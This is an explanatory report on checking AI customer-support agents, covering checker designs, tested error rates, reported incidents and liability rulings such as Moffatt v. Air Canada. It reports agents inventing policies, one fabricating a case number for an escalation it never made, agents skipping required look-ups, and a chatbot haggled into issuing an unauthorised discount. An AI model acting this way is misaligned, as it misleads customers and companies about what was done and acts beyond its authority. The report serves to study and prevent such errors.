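# Checking AI Customer Support Agents Before Their Errors Reach Customers

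## What an AI support agent does and where its work can be checked

An AI support agent is a language-model system that talks to a company's customers and can act in the company's systems. It can look up an order, cancel a booking, change an address or issue a refund. The company gives it a written policy that sets out, for example, who may get a refund and what the customer must confirm first. Language models sometimes produce a rule, price or date that appears nowhere in their source material, and they sometimes break the rules they were given. Some companies therefore add a check, a separate step that judges a proposed reply or action before the reply is sent or the action is taken.

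### One refund request, from message to outcome

Suppose a customer asks a clothing shop to take back a jacket because she dislikes the design. She ordered it 45 days ago and paid $120. The shop follows the sample policy in OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024), a worked example for programmers. The policy gives a full refund within 30 days, half from day 31 to day 60, and nothing after that, so the shop owes her $60. The policy also requires the customer to confirm that she wants a refund before the shop issues it.

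The agent searches the company's documents and retrieves the return policy. It then makes a tool call, a structured request to another system, to read the order, and gets back the date, the price and the account holder's name. It drafts a reply that offers the customer $60 and asks her to confirm. When she agrees, the agent proposes a second tool call to issue the refund. This call is a state-changing action because it moves money, while the first only read a record. Once the payment system reports success, the agent writes that $60 is on its way to her card.

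Commercial products add steps around this core. In *The Fin AI Engine*, Sher describes how Fin, the support agent of the software company Intercom, screens a message for things it should not answer, rewords it to improve the search, and retrieves material. Fin then asks for clarification, takes an action or drafts an answer. Before sending a draft, it checks whether the text answers the question and is based on the company's own content. If a safety condition fails at any stage, Fin hands the conversation to a person, which is called escalation.

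*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reading, writing to records, and communicating, and attaches an audit question to each. In the jacket case, an auditor would ask whether the customer had proved who she was before the agent opened her order, whether the figures in the offer matched the order and the terms matched the policy, whether she agreed before the money moved, and whether the closing message matched what the payment system did. Checking that the final balance is correct would answer only some of these questions.

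### Where a check can sit

**On the incoming request.** *Designing layered guardrails for reliable AI agents* (Bae, 2025) describes how Decagon, a company that sells support agents, uses a model trained to spot manipulation to check the customer's intent at the start of every conversation. Flagged customers get a neutral deflection or are passed to a person. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, such a check runs alongside the agent by default, which saves time. However, OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have run tools when the check flags a request. Developers can make the agent wait for the check instead. A request check does little in the jacket case, because the customer is honest and any mistake by the agent would come later.

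A check on the tool call, before it runs, can inspect the exact refund the agent proposes. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, because in a chain of several agents, OpenAI's input checks cover only the first agent and its output checks cover only the one that writes the final answer. The check can also be in the payment system. Under the default rules in Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a refund that an AI agent starts with a specially tagged access key waits until a designated reviewer approves it.

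A check on tool calls cannot catch a call that the agent fails to make. *LedgerAgent* (2026) analysed one agent design's failures in simulated service tasks and found that 70.3% were missed required actions and 20.4% were actions with wrong details. Often the agent looked up everything it needed, then gave up or transferred the customer when it met an obstacle, such as a limit on payment methods. These proportions might differ for another design.

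**The company can check the draft before sending it.** At Decagon, a "supervisor" model reviews each message for relevance and factual support, and can revise it or trigger an escalation. Checking the draft matters even when the company also checks tool calls well. If the agent offers the jacket's owner $120 and a later check blocks the payment, the company keeps its money but breaks its promise to the customer.

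Conversations can be checked after they end. Support teams have traditionally read a sample of them, while Decagon's monitoring product reviews every one against criteria that the company sets. The review comes too late to help that customer, but a reviewer with the whole conversation can notice that a refund never happened, and the company learns how often its agent makes mistakes.

### Five kinds of error

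| Kind of error | How it would look in the jacket case |
|---|---|
| Invented fact or policy | The agent cites a "loyalty extension" that no document contains. |
| Correct rule misapplied | The agent finds the rule for days 31 to 60 and refuses any refund. |
| Wrong or unauthorised action | The agent refunds $120. |
| Skipped step | The agent pays without verifying that the writer owns the account. |
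| Promise of something never done | The agent writes that it has sent $60 and issues no refund. |

Cao and colleagues found real examples of these errors in transcripts from τ-bench, a test in which a language model plays the customer and the agent under test handles airline or retail requests. One agent announced a 48-hour free cancellation window that was not in the airline's policy. Another claimed that travel insurance would cover a missed meeting, when it covered only health and weather. Agents also changed a destination against the rules, took an action the customer had not explicitly confirmed, and failed to carry out an action after the customer had said yes. The benchmark scored all of these conversations as full successes because its scoring did not cover these errors.

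The boundaries between kinds of error are not sharp. *Beyond IVR* (2026) describes a customer with a credit score of 720 whose agent submits 700, a sample value from the tool's description, so an invented fact leads to a wrong action. Researchers also classify errors differently. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses four classes, including one for misreading complicated tool output and one for stopping too early. Counts of errors by kind are therefore hard to compare between studies.

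### What does the checking

The simplest checker is a fixed rule in code. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* gives an example that permits refunds under $1,000, so a $500 request succeeds and a $2,000 request fails. The rule runs outside the agent's code, so no wording in the conversation can override it. But it would also allow a $120 refund for the jacket, because it tests only the amount. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) points out that even richer rules cannot establish whether the customer agreed to a tool call if they check only the details of the call. By the paper's count, about two thirds of the requirements in the airline policy of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, concern procedure, such as consent, prior look-ups, summaries and the order of steps.

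Checking drafts by text similarity takes little computation. A program compares each sentence with the retrieved documents, using shared words or a numerical representation of meaning, and flags sentences without a close match. The delivery company DoorDash has used such a comparison before a second check by a language model. The method can miss small but decisive differences, such as the one between "full refund within 60 days" and "full refund within 30 days", because the wording is nearly identical.

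An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess another model's output. In OpenAI's 2024 example, the judge scores each sentence of a reply 0 or 1 on factual accuracy, relevance, policy compliance and coherence, and a sentence passes only if it scores 1 on all four. PolicyGuard's judge checks tool calls. It reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool, marks each requirement as met or not met, and then passes the call or blocks it with a short explanation. LLM judges can handle paraphrase and context, but they can also make the mistakes that language models make.

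A formal policy checker applies rules written in a logical language. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. The system allows a tool call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and all the necessary evidence is present and well formed. The researchers proved that the program's decision matches the formal policy for every possible history of events. The proof does not cover the translation of the company's English policy into formal rules, which they reviewed by hand. They formalised only the parts of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

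AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a formal check that turns a draft reply into conditions and claims and tests whether the rules support the claims. For the jacket, the condition would be an order 45 days old and the claim a refund of half the price. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the check's gaps. A language model translates the reply into logic, and the check ignores anything the policy has no variable for. A student's excuse for late homework may be found valid even if it rests on a fake doctor's note, if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

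The last type of checker is a person. In Fin, a company can make the agent pause before a refund or an exception and wait for a decision from outside. Fin's term for this is "human in the loop", although the company's own software may answer the request instead of a person.

### What follows from a verdict

A checker can pass the proposal, send it back with a reason, block it, or escalate it. If the agent drafts a $120 refund offer, the checker can return it with the note "order is 45 days old, half refund applies." The agent can then correct the offer, and the customer notices only a short delay. If the checker blocks the offer without giving a reason, the agent has no explanation to use in correcting it.

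AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* describes how a company's software can act on the findings from these checks. If a reply is valid, the software sends it. If a reply contradicts the rules, the software rewrites it, using the violated rules as feedback, and checks it again. After several failed attempts, it blocks the reply and sends a stock message. If the customer's question is ambiguous or facts are missing, it asks her for clarification. AWS supplies only the findings, so the company has to program these actions itself.

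Designers also have to decide what happens when no verdict arrives. Sankar and colleagues' system blocks the call. Fin ends the procedure and escalates if nobody answers in the set time. But the AWS check lets the reply go out unexamined if a developer calls the model through certain interfaces and forgets to tag the text for checking. No error appears, and the only sign is a usage counter that reads zero.

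### Catch rate, misses and false alarms

Imagine 1,000 proposed replies, 50 of them wrong, and a checker that stops 78.

| | Checker stops it | Checker lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal is wrong | 40 (caught errors) | 10 (misses) |
| Proposal is correct | 38 (false alarms) | 912 (correct passes) |

The catch rate is the share of real errors that the checker stops, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. A miss is an error that it lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of correct proposals that it wrongly stops, here 38 out of 950, or 4%. Even at that rate, 38 of the checker's 78 stops, nearly half, are false alarms. If the agent made only 10 errors in 1,000 proposals, the same rates would give 8 caught errors and about 40 false alarms. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm errors and false alarms each do.

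Published figures often don't measure the share of errors that a judge catches. OpenAI's 2024 example reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00 for its LLM judge, and concludes that the judge identifies hallucinations accurately. But the calculation counts accurate replies as positives. The recall means that practically every sentence from an accurate reply passed, so there were almost no false alarms. The precision means that 3% of the sentences that passed came from inaccurate replies. These two figures don't determine the catch rate. Suppose 100 sentences passed and 3 of them were bad. The judge caught 90% of the bad sentences if there were 30 to begin with, but none if there were only those 3.

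Written replies are usually checked for whether they are grounded, meaning that the sources the agent received support every factual claim. A grounded reply can still be wrong, for example if it faithfully repeats an outdated help page. The standard is also easy to apply too loosely. In OpenAI's example, the judge learns to approve a model answer that states a refund rule and tells a customer she ordered her shirt in the last 30 days. The refund rule is grounded, but nothing in the conversation or the policy gives the date of the order.

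### What "independent" can mean

Vendors and researchers often describe a check as separate or independent, and the word covers at least four arrangements.

The checker may differ from the agent only in its prompt, the written instructions it receives. Kang and colleagues mostly use the same model in both roles, so that any gain comes from the method rather than from a stronger second model. They compare this with a self-check, in which the agent reviews its own pending call again. The checker may also be a different model, like Decagon's separately trained ones, or use a different method, such as code or formal logic. AWS's formal check is only partly different in method because it relies on a language model for translation.

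Finally, the checker may have different information from the agent. Sankar and colleagues' system reads the order and the account from the company's own database and ignores what the agent asserts, so a planted note claiming that the customer has already approved a charge has no effect. A second model or a person who reads only the agent's version of events lacks this protection. Cao and colleagues describe a customer who falsely claimed Gold status with an airline. The agent looked her up and saw that her status was "regular", but then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. Anyone who decided on compensation from that summary alone would have repeated the agent's error.

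## What wrong answers have cost in reported incidents and court rulings

Newspapers, trade sites and one Canadian tribunal have described cases of company chatbots telling customers something false. Most of the known costs are small. The cases are still useful for designing checks, because the false statements arose in different ways, and a check that would have stopped one would have missed another.

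### Air Canada's bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its message linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt paid full price for two one-way tickets and applied for the refund within a week, but Air Canada refused it. In February 2023 an airline representative conceded by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and pointed to the link.

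These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Moffatt had no lawyer and named no legal ground, so the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer must prove five things: the company owed them a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, they reasonably relied on it, and that reliance caused them a loss.

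Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of its site against another. Finally, the airline relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its tickets, but never submitted the relevant part, so this defence failed for lack of proof.

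Air Canada had to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and the price of two bereavement fares, which an airline representative had quoted by telephone at about C$380 each way. The decision contains two addition errors, and its line items give damages of C$670.88. The C$812.02 excludes staff time spent on months of emails and a legal case, which may well have cost the airline more than the damages.

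Comparing the chatbot's message with the bereavement page could have caught this error, since the two contradict each other, though a comparison by shared words might have missed it. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may have sent a sentence that an employee wrote in advance. If so, one careful reading before publication would have caught the error without a check of each conversation.

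### Cursor's login policy

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a programming assistant made by the startup Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. When they wrote to ask why, an email signed "Sam" said this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that Sam was an AI agent and that the policy did not exist. After the story spread among programmers online, cofounder Michael Truell apologised for the "incorrect response" and wrote that the company was investigating a bug.

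Anysphere's loss is hard to estimate. Goldman describes a wave of cancellations but gives no number, and relies on other people's reports that users were leaving. The only former customer Goldman names gave a different reason for leaving: a persistent fault that canned replies never resolved.

In the Air Canada case, a page contradicted the chatbot. Here there was probably no such page, so a checker that looks only for contradictions would have found nothing. A grounding check should have stopped the reply, because no document could have described a policy that did not exist. But blocking the reply would not have produced the right answer. The support documents presumably didn't mention a bug that the company was still investigating, so the checker should have escalated the question to a person. Someone who saw several such questions in one day might also have noticed the bug sooner.

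### When the company's own information is wrong or out of date

In 2026, Who Gives A Crap, an Australian toilet paper subscription company, told its customers that prices would rise "by a few dollars". Because of a typo, one customer's email said that a bamboo subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24 rolls, when the customer would still get 48. When the customer queried the change, the company's AI agent replied that the subscription "will indeed be changing" to 24 rolls and apologised for "unclear messaging". *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) and CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* both retell the story from the news site SmartCompany.

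A grounding check that used the email as its source would have passed this reply, because the reply matched the email exactly. A checker could have caught the error by comparing the reply with the subscription record or the price list, assuming those held the right quantity. A rule against implausible price changes could also have caught it, but only if applied to the price per roll. The total rose by $3.50, which fits "a few dollars". The price per roll went from $1.38 to $2.90, when the real new price was about $1.45.

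CXM proposes instead that when a customer disputes a price or another stated fact, the agent should look it up again in the source system, and hand the conversation to a person if it cannot. This limits the extra work to conversations in which someone has already noticed a problem, but it doesn't help a customer who believes the email and cancels. Who Gives A Crap shut its agent down and sent the customer a correction. Neither account mentions that anyone paid too much, so the company's main loss was probably the work the agent would have done while the company decided what role AI should play in its support.

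In August 2026, the financial app Revolut's AI assistant told a subscriber that the fee for downgrading would be £55 when it should have been zero, according to Subscription Insider's *Revolut AI Misfires as Subscribers Try to Downgrade After Plan Change* (2026), which draws on City AM's reporting. Revolut's Metal and Ultra plans include visits to WeWork's shared offices, and early that month the two companies reduced the locations on offer. Revolut's terms allow a downgrade fee in some cases, but the company had waived it for people leaving because of the WeWork change.

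Here the general rule was real and only the exception was missing. A checker given only the ordinary plan terms could have approved the £55 fee. To catch the error, it would have needed the waiver and the customer's reason for leaving. Even a live look-up of the fee might have failed, because Revolut said the fee-free option had been temporarily unavailable to some users, which suggests that the problem went beyond the chatbot. Whoever grants a temporary exception therefore has to enter it in the source that both the agent and the checker use before customers start asking about it.

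City AM saw one exchange, and nobody has published how many subscribers got the same answer. Revolut apologised. Customers who believed the answer may have kept paying for a plan they no longer wanted. An older Revolut notice warned users that its assistant was fully automated and no human handled their query, so a subscriber who accepted the answer could not count on an employee noticing the mistake.

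Stale information also causes wrong prices. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) discusses pricing errors by the supermarket chain's assistant. A language model has no access to today's prices unless the company connects it to a live database. If the connection is weak, the model can still give old prices, and a checker that reads the same data would approve them.

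### Promises with nothing behind them

Daniel Fisk Bennett, who runs a YouTube channel with more than 140,000 followers, wanted to earn money on Facebook but first had to change his page's name to his legal name. In April 2026 he spent days messaging Meta's AI support agent and asking for a person. When he asked whether the agent was really escalating his request, it said it was and gave him a case number. He then asked whether it had made up the ticket to satisfy him. The agent replied, "Yeah, kinda," and said it had not created a ticket, according to a transcript that Mitchell quotes from the broadcaster KIRO 7.

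That second reply is weak evidence by itself, because Bennett had asked a leading question and a language model that makes up a case number can also make a false admission. The log of the agent's tool calls would settle the matter, and checks should use it too. Before a message reporting a completed action goes out, a program can search the log for a matching successful call. The company's help pages would be no use for this, since they describe what support can do in general, not what the agent did for Bennett.

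Mitchell writes that Meta's agent could not escalate at all. If so, a check would have spared Bennett the false promise but left him stuck in the same conversation. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that a California rule will address this from 1 January 2027 by requiring businesses to try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back.

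Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses the law using a story about a British shop that comes from one anonymous Reddit post from February 2026. According to the post, a customer spent about an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to offer a discount and then increase it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code, although it had no authority to give discounts. The shop's system rejected the code. The customer then paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the order comments. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was invalid.

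The ordering system worked as a check by refusing a code the business had never authorised, but the chatbot's message still caused the owner trouble. Checking drafts could have held back any discount missing from the shop's list of current offers, and checking incoming messages might have flagged an hour of haggling. The shop lost some time and a sale it would not have wanted at that price.

Other customers get such offers without any pressure. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) retells a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC that a car dealer's chatbot offered Zack Giacomelli enough for his BMW X3 to pay off his loan. The dealer soon telephoned to withdraw the offer. A filter for manipulation would not have caught the offer, because the conversation was an ordinary one about a trade-in, and a rule against absurd sums would probably have passed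 a figure that Hughes calls quite reasonable. A dealer who does not want to honour such offers needs a person or an authorised pricing program to confirm the amount before the customer sees it.

### Who answers for what a chatbot says

*Moffatt* is a modest foundation for the law on chatbots because, as Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision. Days after it appeared, the legal academic Steve Hedley called the decision "low-level" and its analysis rather superficial in an email to colleagues headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024). Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a milestone, but also as a small step from earlier law, which already held people liable for the automated tools they had programmed. The airline's defence was also unusually weak, and it did not submit its contract terms. If a company submitted terms that excluded liability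 for chatbot errors, the case would raise a question that Rivers did not have to answer.

No later ruling on a support chatbot has replaced *Moffatt* as the main case in the commentary. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an overview from July, still relies mainly on it. In October, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) wrote in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* that no reported South African case had addressed whether companies are liable for what their chatbots say. They expect South African courts to reason much as Rivers did in *Moffatt*, because the country's law already covers negligent misrepresentation and its consumer protection statute prohibits misleading statements.

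Lawyers in several countries start from the premise that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot be held responsible for its own statements. Clayton Utz's *The Secret Agent* concludes that in Australia someone else must answer for what an AI agent does, and HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* describes the same starting point for England. The taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, released its final statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that "few cases have yet reached the courts" in this area.

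Under that statement, a business may be liable for negligent misstatement, deceit or defamation if it adopted or authorised an AI system's words or held them out as its own, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. A company whose support agent answers in its name on its own website would seem to fit that description easily. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

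A German court has gone further, though in a case about search results rather than customer support. In an interim ruling dated 28 May, the Munich regional court held that the AI summaries in Google's search were Google's own statements (LG München I, 2026). It also held that Google could have compared the summaries with the web pages they drew on, and that users' ability to follow the links was no defence. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it would appeal.

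The cases of the British shop and the car dealer raise a different legal issue from Moffatt's. Moffatt received compensation for relying on false information, while a customer with a discount code or a buy-back offer wants the company to keep a bargain. For that claim, lawyers would usually turn to the rules on agents who act for someone else. A human agent has actual authority to do what the employer has allowed, and apparent authority to do whatever the employer's conduct has led outsiders reasonably to believe is allowed, even if the employer has privately forbidden it.

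Hinojosa, a law student, argues that courts should apply the doctrine of apparent authority to support chatbots, because the company gives the chatbot its brand and an official role and controls how it works, while customers cannot see which promises exceed its authority. One objection is that liability would make companies delay new technology or overspend on compliance. Hinojosa replies that companies are already responsible for junior employees and automated checkouts. Hinojosa would also give little weight to a standard disclaimer, since it would undo the reliance that the doctrine protects.

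Much depends on whether the customer reasonably believed the business had agreed to the deal. The British customer spent an hour pushing the discount up and saw the system reject the code before paying the deposit, so it is hard to claim an honest belief that the shop had agreed. Giacomelli asked for a price through the dealer's own channel and got a plausible one, so his position looks stronger. *Moffatt* does not help with either case, because Rivers treated the chatbot as part of a website and never considered whether it could bind the airline to a deal.

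How much a check helps a company in court depends on the legal claim. A claim for negligent misrepresentation depends on whether the company took reasonable care, and a working check, with records of what it examined and stopped, would be evidence of care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists record-keeping, disclaimers and human oversight among the practical safeguards. Air Canada described no precautions for the tribunal to judge, so how much checking is enough remains open. Under apparent authority, the company would have to honour an offer the customer reasonably believed, however good its check was, so the check would help only by stopping the offer from going out.

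### What incident reports leave out

None of these reports gives the number of conversations that went well, so the cases prove that certain errors happen but can't be used to estimate how often. If an agent answers a million questions a year, one notorious mistake could be among ten errors or a hundred thousand.

The errors that reach the press are also unrepresentative. In January 2024 a customer got the delivery firm DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about its own uselessness, which Fortune (2024) printed. The episode became famous because it was funny, and Fortune's report mentions no customer who lost money. Bennett had a large audience, Cursor's customers are programmers who spend time on the forums where the story spread, and Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued the claim for over a year. A customer who pays a fee she does not owe may never learn of the error or report it.

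Errors in the customer's favour are probably even less visible. Each case above concerns something a chatbot told a customer, not a refund that an agent paid by mistake. That could mean that wrong payments are rare, or that customers who receive too much money seldom tell journalists. The company would find such payments in its own accounts and has little reason to publish them.

Several stories of much larger losses describe mass refunds after chatbot errors, including one about the payment company Klarna on a vendor's blog, but they cite no traceable source. Goldman quotes the head of a security company as linking Klarna's return to human staff with complaints about its chatbot's invented answers. The remark, made in an email, includes no figures or source and does not mention refunds.

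Hindsight also makes checks look more effective than they are. Once an error is known, it is easy to name a record that would have exposed it, but nobody in these cases ran the check on the rest of the company's conversations. A rule that holds back any reply whose price differs from the subscription database would have stopped Who Gives A Crap's mistake. It might also have blocked correct replies about discounts, gift orders or price changes not yet in the database, and incident reports cannot show how many.

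## How often support agents go wrong in benchmark tests

Unlike incident reports, benchmark tests show what share of tasks agents fail, because every agent attempts the same list and a program scores each attempt. The newest scores for support work range from about half of the tasks completed to nearly all of them. On simulated banking requests, the best model at the start of December 2026 was Qwen3.8 Max, which completed 51.3%, according to the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind. On airline requests, GPT-5.1 ranked first on 20 November with 80.0%, according to the *τ²-Bench* page from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. On technical support for mobile phones, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which collects published scores, lists Claude Opus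 4.6 at 99.3%.

All three tests are from the τ-bench family (τ is the Greek letter tau). They measure models following a written policy on their own, not commercial products with checks built around them.

### How the τ-bench tests work

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the first version of *τ-bench* at Sierra, a company that sells support agents. It has 115 tasks for an invented shop and 50 for an invented airline. A model plays the customer, with private instructions about what the customer wants, and the agent has to settle the request by conversation, using its policy and tools. According to *CAST* (2026), the shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change records.

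When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct end state that the task's designers wrote. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the two must be identical, and the agent's messages must contain the information the customer asked for, which the program checks by searching for the expected text. If the jacket refund from earlier were a τ-bench task, a $60 refund on the right order would pass, while a $120 refund or no refund would fail. This scoring is inexpensive and repeatable, but it doesn't check how the agent reached the result.

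*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some of the benchmark tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. The rules exist only in the text the agent reads, so the test measures how well the agent follows rules that the tools don't enforce. A real payment system with its own refund limit would stop some of the same mistakes.

Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), it added 114 phone company tasks in which both the agent and the customer have tools. The agent cannot change a setting on the customer's phone, so it has to talk the customer through the change. Researchers at Amazon later corrected wrong answers, database errors and vague instructions in the tests.

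In March 2026, τ³-bench incorporated many of those corrections and added spoken conversations and the banking tasks. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the earlier tests gave the agent everything it needed at the start. In the banking test, the agent must search 698 internal documents, and it often learns that a tool exists only by reading one of them. Sierra says a task draws on 18.6 documents on average. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks, so the top score roughly doubled in under nine months, if the two testers' set-ups are comparable.

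Agents complete far fewer tasks by voice than by text. In Sierra's results, text agents that reason before answering completed about 85% of tasks, while voice agents completed 26% to 38% on calls with background noise, accents and interruptions. The voice agents often misheard a name or email address, so they could not verify the customer or continue with the task.

### Repeated trials and pass^k

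A score from one attempt per task doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again if another customer made the same request. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all *k* trials. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each trial and the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is about 43%.

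Testers can estimate pass^k from more than *k* trials. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials on a task, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials at a task and *k* = 4, then 15 of the 70 possible groups of four trials contain only successes, or 21%. The benchmark score is the average of this percentage over all tasks.

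Independence is a simplification, because agents tend to do better on some tasks than on others. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^4 is 90% rather than 66%. That agent is easier to supervise, because the company can find the kind of request it fails on and send those customers to a person, whereas an agent whose failures are independent could fail in any conversation.

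### What agents get wrong without a checker

Kang and colleagues also tested three agents without their PolicyGuard checker. They ran each agent four times on 50 airline tasks. The agent should refuse in 24 of the tasks, because the customer wants something the policy forbids, and should act in the other 26 after completing the required steps.

| Agent | Refusal tasks passed in all four trials (of 24) | Action tasks passed in all four trials (of 26) | Overall pass^4 |
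|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18 | 5 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 13 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 6 | 48% |

The overall figures combine two halves with very different results. All three agents were fairly good at refusing but much worse at completing a permitted request in all four attempts. An agent that refused every request might pass most of the refusal tasks every time, and so come close to GPT 5.4's overall score.

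An agent can fail an action task by omitting a required step, without doing anything forbidden. Like *LedgerAgent*, *MANTRA* (2026) found mostly omissions. It generated tests from written procedures, and 76% of the 10,895 failed checks involved a required tool call that the agent had not made. In the τ²-bench domains, the forbidden call that agents made most often was a transfer to a human when the policy expected the agent to handle the request. Such a transfer takes staff time and makes the customer wait, but it doesn't move any money.

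These failure rates can't be used directly in the earlier calculation with 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, because τ-bench counts failed tasks, while a checker judges single replies and tool calls. A failed task might contain ten correct calls and one wrong one, or no wrong call at all because the agent gave up. If an agent fails 20% of its tasks, a checker might need to stop a far smaller share of its proposals.

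### Right result, skipped step

An agent can also pass a task it handled badly. For example, a customer asks to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the database ends in the correct state and the agent passes. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) use the term "near-miss" for cases like this, where the outcome is right but the agent skipped a check that the policy required.

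To find near-misses, the researchers used software to turn a written policy into code that checks state-changing actions, then ran that code on finished conversations. Whenever the code needed a fact, such as the booking date, they searched the agent's earlier tool calls for one that returned it. If there was none, the agent had acted without that information.

Six models each had 200 runs on a corrected version of the airline tasks. Near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed a record, depending on the model. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate, with 17 out of 98 such runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 had 14 out of 116. Near-misses made up 4% to 8.5% of each model's 200 runs.

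The number of near-misses found depends heavily on the detector. One of the researchers read about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7% of the runs for each of two agents. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels exactly, and the team used it for the main results. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17% and 20% of the same runs because it overlooked information that the agents had retrieved. The check that agents skipped most often was looking up a flight's status with a tool that the researchers had added to the test.

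A later audit in *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted calls instead of runs. In an unchecked agent's successful runs, 25.4% of state-changing calls on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks were missing at least one required look-up. These higher figures do not mean that agents got worse, because the unit of counting and the set of required look-ups both changed. Both methods could also miss cases where an agent performs a required check and then acts against its result, since an audit that only records whether the look-up took place would count that agent as informed. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of how well agents follow long rule documents in several kinds of work, found that agents often make this error.

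A near-miss does no harm as long as customers are honest and remember correctly. Rabinovich and colleagues also describe a clinic where Gold members pay less. When a customer booking an appointment mentioned being a Gold member, nearly every agent calculated the price without looking up the membership, so a customer who lied would have got the discount.

Some other rule violations hardly matter to customers. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect τ²-bench scores and found that the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Claude did this in 128 of 140 runs. Agents also sometimes added up prices themselves instead of using the required calculator. In the paper's example, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507. To count the conversations that went wrong, a company would have to separate these violations from ones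 like a skipped identity check.

### When the law prescribes the steps

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the result and the process separately. Its 120 tasks cover banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one, a customer reports an unauthorised payment by telephone to a bank that requires written confirmation. US rules then oblige the bank to tell the customer this during the call and to give an address for sending the confirmation. An agent that left out this notice would fail on process, even if it filed the same dispute as an agent that gave it.

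Of 840 runs across seven models, 582 (69.3%) reached the right result, but only 116 (13.8%) also satisfied every process requirement. Four in five of the runs with the right result therefore contained at least one violation that a score based on results would have missed. These violations occurred even though the test's software, in the standard set-up, prevented one obvious error by submitting a request only after the customer had confirmed the details.

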